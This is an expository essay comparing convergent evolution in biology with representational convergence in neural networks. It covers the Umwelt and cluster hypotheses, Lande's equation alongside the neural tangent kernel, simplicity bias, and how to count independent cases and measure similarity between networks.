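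On this view, there is no single best way to represent the world, because the value of a detail depends on what a system needs to do and the resources needed to represent it. We would need a brain about ten times larger to see our whole visual field as sharply as we see its centre. A network that identifies dog breeds needs different features from one that detects tumours, but neither represents the world more accurately.

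Bosch and colleagues argue that so many networks resemble one another and the human brain because researchers have compared a narrow sample. Vision models learn from photographs that people took of places where people live. Their training objectives often use categories that people named, or aim for representations that suit human tasks. Most of the models are convolutional networks or transformers, and common designs borrow ideas from human vision, such as processing an image in successive stages. The resemblance might therefore hold only for systems that develop in human-like conditions.

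This is the same problem as counting many closely related lineages as evidence for a general law. It weakens the evidence for universal representations, but it doesn't show that a more varied sample would give a different result. If all good systems approach one representation, their remaining differences should be errors particular to each system. Researchers call this the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families. To make the case against convergence, Bosch and colleagues argue that these differences are often systematic and useful.

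Their examples include bogong moths, which have visual neurons that help them steer by the stars, and mantis shrimps, which have sixteen types of light receptor where humans have three. People also differ according to what they have learned. Learning to read can produce a specialised brain region, and so can playing a lot of Pokémon as a child. A well-known difference between people and networks is that image classifiers tend to rely on texture, while people rely more on overall shape.

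The animal examples are good evidence of adaptation but weaker evidence against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because that hypothesis is about increasingly capable models. Bosch and colleagues expect that a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not develop human representations. That seems plausible, since the bee's body and needs would still differ from a human's, but nobody has tested it.

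The evidence from networks has a different weakness, because a systematic difference can also be a systematic mistake. Classifiers may rely on texture because it works well enough on their training photographs, and harder or more varied training might change that. Bosch and colleagues also mention differences between networks with different random starting weights. If everything else is the same, these differences cannot be adaptations to different conditions and look more like the contingency that Gould emphasized.

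The hypothesis allows for some universal features. Echolocation, vision, touch and whiskers provide very different information, but all of them can reveal a solid obstacle. Bosch and colleagues would explain a shared representation of obstacles by the overlapping needs of the animals that use these senses. They disagree with universalists mainly about how common and important such features are.

They predict that systems that develop in similar conditions will form clusters with similar representations. These clusters could also move together or apart as conditions change. Current networks and human brains might belong to one cluster, while mice, or networks trained in more mouse-like conditions, might belong to another that partly overlaps with it. But researchers need to specify the relevant conditions before comparing systems. Otherwise the hypothesis would rule nothing out, because they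 could explain any agreement by some overlap in conditions and any disagreement by some difference.

### Human data about one world

A universalist can accept that people produced the data but argue that the data still record one world. For example, other researchers had found that language models represent celestial objects as if on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the models' activations and found the spherical equivalent of Fourier waves in five of seven models. They then used four old astronomy books, totalling only 131,000 tokens, to test whether word statistics could produce this arrangement.

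The positions they recovered had an average similarity of 0.55 to the true positions in the sky, about what their theory predicts for so little text. They had chosen books that serve as star guides, whose writers have good reason to mention neighbouring stars together. These writers chose what to write about but not where the stars are, so models that agree on such an arrangement share something that came from the sky, even though it reached them through human writing.

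The same theory works equally well for things people invented. Storan and colleagues applied it to the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Chords that differ by a fifth, a basic interval in Western music, ended up next to each other on a circle, and the predicted positions matched the actual ones with a similarity of 0.98. Networks trained on these chorales might all learn that circle, but it would mainly reflect how Bach composed. Human data can contain information about both the world and human habits, and we cannot tell which a shared feature reflects from the models' agreement alone.

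Universalists can also point out that when a language model trained only on text agrees with a vision model trained only on images, the agreement cannot come from shared examples. But people produced both kinds of data and can still influence both models through it. They photograph many of the things they write about, and they describe pictures using categories that are useful to them.

Koepke and colleagues, who describe the two kinds of model as having "overlapping Umwelten", also point out that the usual test pairs each image with exactly one caption, although many captions could describe an image and many images could fit a caption. When they allowed several valid matches, agreement fell. The coarse agreement that remains is hard to interpret because people usually have separate names for things that really do differ, so both views predict it.

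Comparisons with the brain give universalists a further argument. Van Bree (2024), in *When neural network representations converge*, discusses a study by Chen and Bonner, who extracted many dimensions of variation from a large set of vision networks. Human brain activity best predicted the dimensions that other networks shared. Van Bree notes that networks might share dimensions because they were trained on the same data set, but that people did not learn to see from it. Like Simony and colleagues, he suggests that a shared task may explain the match.

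The people in the scanner had grown up among the kinds of things that people photograph, so the Umwelt hypothesis also predicts this result. How the networks are built may contribute too, because the dimensions that untrained networks shared were also somewhat brain-like.

### What would separate the two views

If there is one common endpoint, the differences between models trained in different conditions should shrink as the models become more capable, and any that remain should vary from one training run to the next. If there are clusters, models trained in the same conditions should keep sharing the same differences from other models, even when all of them are very capable. Koepke's results look more like clusters, one for vision models and one for language models, but these could come from shared designs instead of shared data.

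A more direct test keeps the design fixed and changes the training data. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained three copies of the same vision transformer from scratch, each on 10 million images. One learned from everyday photographs, another from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells. They then used everyday pictures to compare all three with human brain activity.

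All three models became more brain-like during training, but the one trained on everyday photographs became the most so. It matched even the primary visual cortex, which processes simple features such as edges, better than the others did. Raugel and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of image share some low-level statistics, which are enough to start the development of brain-like representations, and that the rest of the development depends on more human-like data.

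Universalists can point to the improvement from training on images that look nothing like ordinary human surroundings, and Bosch and colleagues can point to the gap that remained. The shared improvement could also depend on the models' shared architecture. The gap is hard to interpret too, because the satellite and cell models were tested on everyday pictures without having been trained on any, so their lower scores might partly reflect unfamiliar test images. Raugel and colleagues compared the three kinds of image at only one model size, so we do not know whether the gap would shrink in larger models, as universalists should expect.

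Repeating the comparison at several model sizes and with several architectures would help, since a feature can also depend on a model's design. Fu and colleagues, for example, traced number features partly to the tokenizer. Researchers could also use data further from human perception, such as recordings of echolocation. If capable models trained on echoes and on photographs arranged the same objects in the same detailed way, without people having labelled or selected those objects for either model, the result would be much harder to explain with the Umwelt hypothesis than the agreement between today's image and text models. If each kind of model instead kept its own arrangement across many runs and designs, even as it became more capable, it would be hard to keep treating the differences as errors.

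## Where gradient descent behaves like selection and where the network's construction decides

Selection and gradient descent both improve a system in small steps. Each step depends on how steeply performance rises in a given direction and how easily the system can change in that direction. The optima reading relies on the first factor and the constraint reading on the second. Biologists and machine-learning researchers have each written an equation that separates these factors, and the two equations have nearly the same form.

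### Two equations

Lande's equation, named after the geneticist Russell Lande, predicts how selection changes a population's average traits over one generation:

Δz̄ = G β

Here z̄ is the list of average traits, such as body length and fin size. The selection gradient β measures how fast fitness rises as each trait increases while the others stay the same. G describes the heritable variation available to selection. *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures* (Watanabe, 2023) defines it as the additive genetic covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries measure the heritable variation in each trait, and the others measure how much two traits vary together. If animals with genes for long bodies also tend to have genes for large fins, selection for length will enlarge the fins too.

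The equation mostly keeps track of how a trait's average changes when fitter individuals leave more offspring. The average changes by the covariance between the trait and fitness, which equals the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. Only heritable variation counts, because other differences are not passed on. The usual form also assumes a very large sexual population and traits that depend on many genes of small effect. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* warns that real populations often fail to change as predicted, or change in the opposite direction, because the traits are correlated with others that nobody measured.

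Gradient descent changes a network's parameters, so it takes one more step to see what happens to the outputs. Let f be the list of the network's outputs on its training examples. A small change in the parameters changes each output in proportion to how sensitive that output is to each parameter. Combining this with the update rule gives, for small steps,

Δf ≈ −η K ∇L

where η is the learning rate and ∇L now gives how fast the loss would rise if each output rose. The minus sign is there because training lowers a loss, while selection raises fitness. K is the *neural tangent kernel*. Its entry for two examples is

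K(x, x′) = ∇θ f(x) · ∇θ f(x′)

K(x, x′) measures how much the output on x′ changes when gradient descent adjusts the parameters to change the output on x. As Simon and colleagues explain, the architecture and the current parameters determine K, so K describes which functions a network of a given design learns easily.

G and K both turn a pressure into a change, and they have similar origins. Let J be the table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. Then K is J multiplied by its own transpose, J Jᵀ. If an animal's traits depended smoothly on many genetic values, and those values all varied independently by the same small amount, G would be a constant times J Jᵀ, where J now describes how strongly each trait responds to each genetic value through development. Each matrix would then show which changes in outputs or traits are easy to produce by adjusting the parameters or genetic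 values.

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) fits selection, gradient descent and many other methods into one equation, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The force f pushes towards better performance, the metric M rescales the push in each direction, b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. For selection, M is the covariance matrix of the population. Frank stresses that the law is a way of dividing change into parts, not an empirical hypothesis. The shared form therefore can't show whether lineages and networks converge for the same reason, which depends on what G and K look like in practice.

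### A lineage that stops below the peak

Suppose fitness depends on two traits and has one peak, at (1, 1), and a population starts at (0, 0). Let the selection gradient be a tenth of the remaining distance in each trait:

β = 0.1 × (1 − z₁, 1 − z₂)

Suppose G = diag(1, 0.1), so that heritable variance is 1 in the first trait and 0.1 in the second, and the two traits don't tend to vary together. Each generation, the population then closes 10% of the remaining gap in the first trait but only 1% in the second. After 50 generations it is at about (0.995, 0.395), which is almost all the way to the peak in the first trait and less than halfway in the second. After 500 generations the second trait has reached 0.993. The population gets to the peak, and G affects only its route and speed.

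With G = diag(1, 0), the first trait evolves as before and the second never changes. The population stops at (1, 0), although selection on the second trait is still as strong as at the start. Every lineage with this G would stop there, and a biologist who saw only where the lineages ended up might mistake (1, 0) for the peak. To check, the biologist would have to measure the fitness of animals with more of the second trait, and these populations do not produce any. Alberch and Gale's toe experiments did not include the corresponding measurement.

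The two populations would be hard to tell apart early on. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, a study of wild red deer, uses a measure called evolvability, the size of the response in the direction of selection relative to the strength of selection:

e(β) = βᵀGβ / |β|²

In the first generation this is 0.55 for the population with a little variation in the second trait and 0.50 for the one with none. G turns the response away from the direction of selection by about 39 degrees in the first population and 45 in the second, but only the first can ever reach the peak. The optima reading can therefore hold even when the available variation is strongly biased, provided that some variation exists in every direction and the peak stays in place long enough. It fails if development cannot produce the variants at all.

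The same numbers apply to a network trained on two examples, each with a target output of 1, using a squared-error loss, a learning rate of 0.1 and K = diag(1, 0.1). If K stays fixed, the two outputs pass through exactly the values that the two traits did, and after 50 steps the network has learned only one of the examples. If training stops there, every network with this K will have the same gap.

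K can also be zero in some directions. For example, suppose a network's first step converts every picture to greyscale, and two training pictures differ only in a colour that this step removes. The network will always give both pictures the same output. If the targets are 1 and 0, both outputs will settle at 0.5 in every run.

Large networks rarely get stuck like this on their training data. They usually have more parameters than training examples, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that training routinely brings the training error to nearly zero. This seems to favour the optima reading, but only for inputs in the training set. The loss doesn't act directly on the outputs for other inputs, which change only because the network uses the same parameters for every input.

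### One example and two models

A linear model with two weights is enough to show the effect. It multiplies its two inputs by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. The training set contains a single example, the input (1, 2) with the target output 5, so any weights that satisfy

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

fit perfectly. These include (5, 0), (0, 2.5), (1, 2) and infinitely many others.

With a loss of half the squared error, the gradient is the error multiplied by the input, so it always points along (1, 2) or directly away from it. If both weights start at zero, they therefore stay in the ratio of 1 to 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes the weights to (0.5, 1) and the output to 2.5. The second takes them to (0.75, 1.5) and the output to 3.75. Each step halves the remaining error, and the weights approach (1, 2). Any other learning rate small enough for training to converge leads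 to the same weights.

Now suppose an engineer builds the model to double the first input before applying its weights. The weights then multiply (2, 2), so they stay equal and reach 1.25 each, since 2 × 1.25 + 2 × 1.25 = 5. Because the first input is doubled, the effective weights on the original inputs are (2.5, 1.25), which also fit the example perfectly.

Every run of the plain model from zero ends at (1, 2), and every run of the other ends at (2.5, 1.25). The data allow both solutions, but a researcher who trained a thousand copies of only one model would see them all reach the same solution and might conclude that the data allow no other. The two models give different outputs for new inputs such as (1, 0), where the plain model gives 1 and the other gives 2.5.

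The kernel accounts for the difference. After training on one example, the output on a new input x′ is

f(x′) = 5 × K(x′, x) / K(x, x)

For the plain model, K(x, x) is 5 and K(x′, x) is 1, which gives 1. Doubling the first input changes these to 8 and 4, which gives 2.5. The engineer changed K without changing the data, the loss or the set of functions the model could represent.

### What the data leave open

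The example follows a general rule for linear models, in which the training data determine only part of the weights and the model's construction determines the rest. We can split the weights into a part made from combinations of the training inputs and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part has no effect on the training outputs, and so none on the loss. *Direction Matters* (2020) points out that every gradient is a combination of training inputs, so gradient descent can never move in the perpendicular directions. It ends at the perfect fit closest to where it started, and the model's construction determines how that closeness is measured. If the weights start at zero, this is the fit with the shortest weight vector, called the minimum-norm solution.

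The final weights also depend on the starting weights. If the plain model starts at (1, 0) instead of zero, it ends at (1.8, 1.6), which fits equally well. Runs from different random starting weights would therefore end at different weights, and more training would never remove the differences, though they stay small if the starting weights are small. This dependence on the starting point is closer to Gould's contingency than to inherited construction or a best solution.

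More data can remove both effects. Suppose a second example pairs the input (1, 0) with the output 3. Only the weights (3, 1) fit both examples, so both models reach them from any starting point. This is a small case of the contravariance principle, since each independent example removes one direction in which the weights can vary. A linear model with a thousand weights and a hundred independent examples still has 900 such directions, and its construction and starting point determine the weights along them.

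*Implicit regularization*, or implicit bias, is a preference that training introduces without anyone writing it into the loss. Changing how the parameters enter the model can alter this bias more than doubling an input does. Suppose each effective weight is the square of a parameter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that, from small starting values, this model reaches the non-negative solution with the smallest sum of weights. For our single example, that solution is (0, 2.5), so the first input has no effect. If both parameters start at 0.01 and the steps are small, training ends near (0.016, 2.49). The parameter for the larger input grows faster, and its lead keeps growing because each parameter's growth rate is proportional to its current size.

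Real designs have biases of this kind. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) cites a proof that linear convolutional classifiers tend towards solutions with a small norm in the Fourier domain, where weights are written as sums of waves, and that the exact bias depends on the number of layers. According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), the bias of some linear networks also changes as the starting weights get larger. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that the optimizer matters too, because different optimizers can reach different perfect fits. "Construction" therefore has to include the scale of the starting weights and the optimizer as well as the architecture.

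### Why simple outcomes are common

Some of these preferences belong to one particular design, but a preference for simple outcomes seems to appear in a wide range of systems, including genes and neural networks. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) explains this preference with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey typing digits at random will almost never produce "01" repeated 500 times, because that takes 1,000 correct keystrokes. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types, a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times is enough. Random programs are therefore much more likely to produce patterns with short descriptions than patterns that need long ones.

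Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, turned this into a bound for maps that are less powerful than a general-purpose computer. If we choose inputs at random, the probability of an outcome x satisfies roughly

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x)−b)

K(x) now stands for the complexity of x, not the kernel. Ideally, this is the length of the shortest program that produces x. No general method can compute that length, so researchers estimate it by how well a compression program shrinks a description of x. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the outcome.

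The bound applies to maps with simple rules, many possible outcomes and far more inputs than outcomes. The maps must also be nonlinear, and they must not produce simple patterns that look random, like the digits of π. In one test, Dingle and colleagues used RNA, a molecule built from four chemical letters whose order determines how it folds. There are about 1.3 × 10³³ sequences of 55 letters but only about 10¹³ folding patterns. Fewer than 0.1% of the patterns account for more than half of the sequences, and these common patterns are simple. With their estimate of a = 0.32, ten more units of complexity divide the maximum probability by about nine.

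The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple outcome can still be rare. Not every biased map favours simplicity, either. Dingle and colleagues also tried a map that multiplied its input by a 32 × 32 table of random +1s and −1s and then recorded which results were negative. Some outcomes were far more common than others, but which ones were common depended on the particular table, not on their complexity. Two systems with the same table would often agree on arbitrary outcomes, whereas two systems with different but simple rules may agree because both favour simple outcomes.

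### From common variants to evolved ones

Selection can only favour a variant that has appeared. Suppose mutation produces variant A a thousand times as often as variant B, and B is ten times as likely to spread once it appears. The odds are then about a hundred to one that the population acquires A first. If it cannot easily get from A to B afterwards, it will keep the worse variant. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* reports that a strong bias in mutation towards some variants can have this effect in computer simulations.

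Johnston and colleagues tested the idea with simulated shapes that assemble themselves from square tiles. Selection favoured shapes made of exactly 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 such shapes were equally fit. Only 17 of them, about one in a million, have the highest kinds of symmetry, but those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the evolving populations. Differences in fitness could not have caused this preference for symmetry.

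Nobody can set the fitnesses of natural RNA equal, so Johnston and colleagues compared the folding patterns in a database of natural molecules with those of random sequences. The 40,554 natural molecules of 30 letters folded into 17,603 of roughly 3 million possible patterns, and a pattern's frequency in nature correlated with its frequency in random sequences at 0.71. For molecules of 100 letters, sorted into much broader shapes, the correlation was 0.92. Random sampling predicts the shapes of these molecules strikingly well, given that they have passed through natural selection. Selection may still have determined which sequences survived within each shape, and Johnston and colleagues accept that it plays some role.

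This evidence supports the constraint reading for small molecules but may not extend to the traits usually discussed in debates about convergence. Johnston and colleagues think the bias may be weak for traits that depend on many genes, where the population already contains plenty of variation in most directions. Lande's equation works best for these traits. A dolphin's body shape depends on many genes, so the RNA results do little to explain why ichthyosaurs evolved a similar one.

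As with the hammerhead ribozyme, the bias is not an inherited accident of the kind Gould had in mind. Convergence caused by such a bias would be repeatable, but it would not be evidence that few solutions work well.

### The same bias in networks

Mingard, Louis and colleagues asked how often a network with random parameters produces each possible function. They worked mainly with functions that take seven binary digits and return a 0 or a 1. There are 128 such inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They sampled the parameters of a ten-layer network 100 million times to estimate P(f), the probability that the network computes the function f before training.

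Simple functions were far more likely than complex ones, with probability roughly proportional to 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the function's complexity. A function ten units simpler than another is about a thousand times as likely, but there are about a thousand times as many functions at the higher complexity. These effects cancel, so the untrained network is about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity. By contrast, a learner that picked uniformly from all functions would almost always pick a complex one.

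Training on a data set S then removes the functions that do not fit. If training worked like drawing random parameters until the network fitted the data, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each function that fits as

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Dividing by P(S) leaves the ratios between them unchanged, so a fitting function that was a thousand times as likely as another before training is still a thousand times as likely afterwards. This is the rule from the two-weight example in terms of probability. The data exclude functions, and construction ranks the ones that remain.

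Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent in their system produces each function with roughly the same probability as drawing parameters at random, and an earlier study found the same for other networks and data sets. This is probably because functions with a high P(f) occupy more of the parameter space, so a path from a random starting point is more likely to reach them.

They also varied the strength of the preference for simplicity to see whether it mattered. In tanh networks, drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution weakens it. They trained networks with the stronger and weaker preferences on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half, and a learner that chose among them with equal probability did no better than guessing. The networks with the stronger preference made far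 fewer errors than the others when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

This is good evidence that the bias affects what networks learn, because the data and the network's layout stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about larger systems. Widening the starting weights also worsened performance on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images, but those networks were too large to calculate the probabilities directly in the same way. Even in the small system, 1,000 random starts led to many different functions, though the runs were similar in kind because of their shared bias toward simplicity.

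### Simple by whose measure

Mingard and colleagues suggest, much as Huh and colleagues did, that networks do so well on scientific problems because their bias matches something deep about the natural world. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects that explanations based on simplicity are incomplete, because nobody has proved that preferring simpler models among those that fit the training data perfectly helps a learner generalize. Classical learning theory has a proof only for restricting the learner to a simple class of models.

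A network might also count as simple only under a measure that suits it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that any predictor can be described as favouring simplicity under some way of measuring length, and expresses doubt that the networks' preference approximates a universal one. Mingard and colleagues can reply that several complexity measures gave similar results. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that small weights and short programs are closely linked. The two-weight example suggests some caution, though, because (1, 2) and (2.5, 1.25) are each the shortest solution in their own model's parameters, and neither is obviously the simpler account of the data.

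None of this affects the explanation of convergence, which requires only that networks share the bias.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Networks are trained on an explicit loss that usually stays the same throughout training. Fitness depends on changing weather, predators and rivals, so a peak may move before a slowly evolving trait reaches it. A fixed loss favours the optima reading because it gives the directions that training learns slowly time to reach the optimum. This supports the optima reading more strongly for networks' behaviour than for their internal features, since the loss usually scores only outputs and different features can produce the same outputs.

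Selection can't move a population in a direction where it has no heritable variation, whereas gradient descent doesn't have to wait for a useful mutation. This also favours the optima reading. But gradient descent trains a single network, so if that network is heading for a mediocre solution, no better variant can displace it. The outcome therefore depends more on the network's construction and starting point. Frank describes some training methods as partly population-like because they average gradients over a batch of examples or over recent steps, but this averaging smooths the path of one network and doesn't create competing networks.

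**A kernel that changes with learning.** The two-weight models had a fixed kernel, and so do very wide networks under one standard way of scaling their weights. In such training, which researchers call *lazy*, the outputs change but the hidden activations barely move, so any features that the networks share were there from the start. In *rich* training, the features change and K changes with them. Simon and colleagues show the difference with a network of 200 hidden units that learns to imitate a "teacher" network with only three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by a small number, its units had to change a lot, and they lined up with the teacher's three directions. The units hardly moved when the multiplier was large, though the error still fell.

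Rich training favours the optima reading, because the task changes K, and so changes what is easy to learn. Selection can change G as well, but it often uses up variation in the traits it acts on, whereas training can make K better suited to the task. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that K came to match the target more closely during training, especially at larger learning rates. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) followed the kernel for ten training points over 800 passes through the data in one vision transformer. The kernel changed sharply during the first 50 passes and then stayed almost fixed, so much of the change may happen early. Later training in such a network may therefore resemble the two-weight example, but with a kernel partly shaped by the task. The network's construction still matters, because the scale of the output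 can determine whether training is rich or lazy.

**Designed architecture and evolved development.** The development of two lineages drifts apart after they separate, whereas a thousand training runs can share exactly the same architecture. This favours the constraint reading, because the networks' machinery is more alike than that of any two species, and engineers could have chosen a different design. But engineers also keep the designs that perform well, so an architecture can reflect the tasks on which they tested it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* describes work that traces the simplicity bias to the ReLU nonlinearity and finds the bias nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables. The same bias might therefore lead networks that share the ReLU to agree on a good solution for images and a poor one for tables.

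## Counting independent cases and deciding when two features are the same

If networks that share a bias agree on a poor solution, adding more networks with the same bias will not expose the mistake. We need to know how many of the agreeing cases are independent, whether the features they seem to share are the same, and how much agreement would occur by chance. Biologists have faced the same questions about species.

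### Related species

Thousands of bird species have wings, but they count as one case of wings evolving because they all inherited wings from a common ancestor. To count cases, biologists place the species on a family tree, estimate which ancestors had the trait, and count the branches on which it evolved. Speed and Arbuckle (2016), in *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*, describe this as the simplest way to identify convergence. If 12 of 40 related species have webbed feet, for example, the tree might show anywhere from one to 12 separate origins.

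Traits with separate origins can still be less than fully independent. In *Addressing convergence in the emerging era of structural phylogenetics*, Dixson and Azad (2026) object to defining convergence as similarity between unrelated lineages, because all known organisms are probably related. They prefer to speak of similar traits in lineages that have diverged, which makes independence a matter of degree. In proteins, some changes that were once harmful become tolerable as species diverge, and some that were tolerable become harmful. Mendes and colleagues (2016) explain that two lineages therefore become less likely to make the same change over time. Close relatives should converge more often than distant ones, even if selection acts on both in the same way.

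Genes can also pass directly from one species to another, which biologists call horizontal gene transfer. For example, the plasmids that let wild *E. coli* feed on citrate can move between bacteria. The ability would then appear on two separate branches of the bacterial family tree and seem to have evolved twice, even though the second bacterium got it from the first. Dixson and Azad don't think transfer rules out convergence, however, because a transferred gene may be the starting point for further evolution in its new host.

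Biologists sometimes cannot tell whether similar structures came from a common ancestor. Many enzyme families share a barrel-shaped fold called the TIM barrel, but their sequences are not appreciably similar. Biologists usually assume that the families inherited the fold from a remote ancestor. Dixson and Azad think that convergence is also plausible and that researchers often overlook it.

### Related networks

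Separately trained networks start from different random weights, but they are not fully independent. Large language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, books and computer code. Developers also reuse tokenizers and copy one another's architectures, so most current language models are transformers.

The closest counterpart to gene transfer is *distillation*, in which engineers train one model to imitate another's outputs. The new model may acquire a feature that it would not have learned from ordinary data. It did not discover that feature independently, even though it inherited no parameters. The same thing can happen by accident when a model trains on text from the web, which now includes a good deal of writing by earlier models.

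Shared mistakes are a useful sign of such connections, since two models can give the same right answer simply because it is right. In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro describes a companion study in which three language models from different companies forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation may come from the questions, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The models' tendencies to guess too high or too low on particular topics are stronger evidence. They closely matched the biases that human forecasters had shown before ChatGPT was available, so the models probably learned them from human writing.

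The usual comparisons between networks therefore differ a lot in what agreement can tell us:

| Comparison | What the networks share | What agreement counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Two random seeds | Architecture, data, objective and training method | The feature depended on lucky starting weights |
| Two sizes of one model | Usually the data, tokenizer and general design; sometimes the smaller imitates the larger | The feature needs one particular size |
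| Two objectives, same architecture and data | The inputs and the design | The feature depends on one objective |
| Two architectures, same data | The inputs, usually the objective, and often parts such as the nonlinearity | The feature depends on a part that only one design has |
| Language models from two companies | Much of the text and the transformer design; possibly each other's outputs | The feature depends on one company's methods |
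| A text model and an image model | People's choice of what to record, and often the transformer design | The feature depends on shared examples or one kind of input |

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, reports that networks differing only in their random seeds come to share compact sets of dimensions in their lower layers early in training, while their higher layers keep changing. It also reports that networks trained with and without labels are very similar in their middle layers but differ in their last ones, where the networks trained with labels emphasize the classes.

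Two convolutional networks agree strongly in their early layers, but a convolutional network and a vision transformer differ there and are more alike in their later layers. The early agreement may therefore come partly from the convolutional design. The later agreement is harder to attribute to parts that only one design has, though it could still come from shared photographs or labels. Researchers measured the later agreement with CKA, so the networks' width and depth may also have affected the scores.

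### Fourteen repeated inventions

Spiro's main evidence of convergence comes from the designs themselves. The traits invented most often, five times each, are attention (which lets a network weight parts of its input by their relevance), feature normalization (which keeps activations within a standard range), gating, positional encoding and contrastive self-supervised learning. Attention, normalization and gating each still have four origins under a stricter rule that requires different fields of application and no shared authors.

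Even the stricter rule doesn't establish independence. A video researcher can read about attention in machine translation and adapt it without sharing an author with the earlier work. Spiro recognizes that ideas spread through conferences and preprints, and treats the counts as upper bounds.

The paper also reports that convergence per lineage is about 50,000 times as intense in AI design as in biology. This number depends almost entirely on what counts as a lineage. Five inventions among roughly 20 major research groups is 0.25 per group. Seven origins of camera eyes among about two million species is 0.0000035 per species, which is about 70,000 times lower. But a species is not much like a research group, and most species descend from ancestors that either already had a camera eye or never came close to evolving one.

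Spiro takes the repeated inventions as a sign that few designs work well. To support that, we would also need to know how often engineers solved the same problems in other ways, which we cannot learn from the catalogue because it includes only traits invented at least three times. The catalogue does show that engineers in several fields found the same devices useful. But once most laboratories use such a device, researchers have fewer networks without it to compare, so it is harder to tell whether a learned feature depends on it.

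### How finely to describe a trait

Whether a trait evolved twice also depends on how we describe it. The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised this problem in *Another view of life* (2005), a review of Conway Morris's *Life's Solution*. For example, an article from the National Center for Science Education explains that a definition of intelligence that includes plants makes it almost certain that intelligence evolved repeatedly.

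The number of times eyes have evolved also depends on the definition. If an eye is any organ that detects light, a great many lineages have evolved one. If it must have a lens that focuses an image onto a retina, the number falls. If the receptors must also face the light, octopuses qualify and humans do not. McConwell (2019), in *Walking the Line*, likewise warns that the eyes of mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses differ in both structure and function. The same animals can count as convergent under a broad description, but a narrow enough one can always rule convergence out.

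*Combing Transcriptomes for Secrets of Deep-Sea Survival* shows that a single case can be compared at different levels. Several distantly related comb jellies have adapted to similar depths. They might have changed the same position in a protein, different positions in the same gene, or different genes in the same metabolic pathway. For example, one species might have improved a weak enzyme while another supplies the weak enzyme with more material to work on, so that the pathway produces the same amount in both. This would count as convergence at the level of the pathway but not of the individual enzymes.

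The right level depends on what we want to infer. *Convergence and Reducibility as Transferability Filters in Biomimetic Design*, written for engineers who borrow ideas from nature, points out that a shared function shows only that many organisms face a real problem, not that they solve it in the same way. An argument that few solutions exist therefore needs evidence that the solutions themselves are similar. Speed and Arbuckle think that traits alike in function and at several levels of form are the most constrained.

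Convergence can still be useful evidence despite this criticism. Currie (2013), in *Convergence as Evidence*, argues that it plays a central part in confirming hypotheses about adaptation. A biologist can use a trait and its environment in one lineage to explain a similar trait in another. The explanation carries over only as far as the traits and environments match, so the description has to be detailed enough to include whatever explains the trait.

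Spiro compares attention with camera eyes because both gather information selectively. That criterion is too broad to show that two features are the same, since ears, whiskers and search engines also meet it.

### Similarity measures

In comparisons between networks, the level of detail in the description depends on the similarity measure. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) describes choosing a measure as a commitment about what matters in the two systems, and notes that the field has no clear guidelines for interpreting the scores.

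*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compares three measures of similarity between vision networks. Linear regression allows any weighted combination of one network's units to predict a unit in the other. Procrustes alignment allows only rotations and reflections, so it preserves the distances between items. Permutation matching only pairs up units, so it ignores only differences in their order.

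In the earlier example, one layer has units z₁ and z₂, which we now assume are independent with equal variance, and another has z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Linear regression gives a perfect score, and so does Procrustes alignment once we rescale the activations, because the second pair is the first pair rotated and reflected. But the best correlation between single units is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Whether the networks have the same features depends on whether we care about the information in each layer or about what each unit does.

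For real networks, Kapoor and colleagues found that Procrustes alignment did nearly as well as linear regression. The permutation scores were lower but well above chance, so individual units also matched to some extent across networks. Unfamiliar kinds of test image increased the differences between networks in later layers, while the early layers stayed similar.

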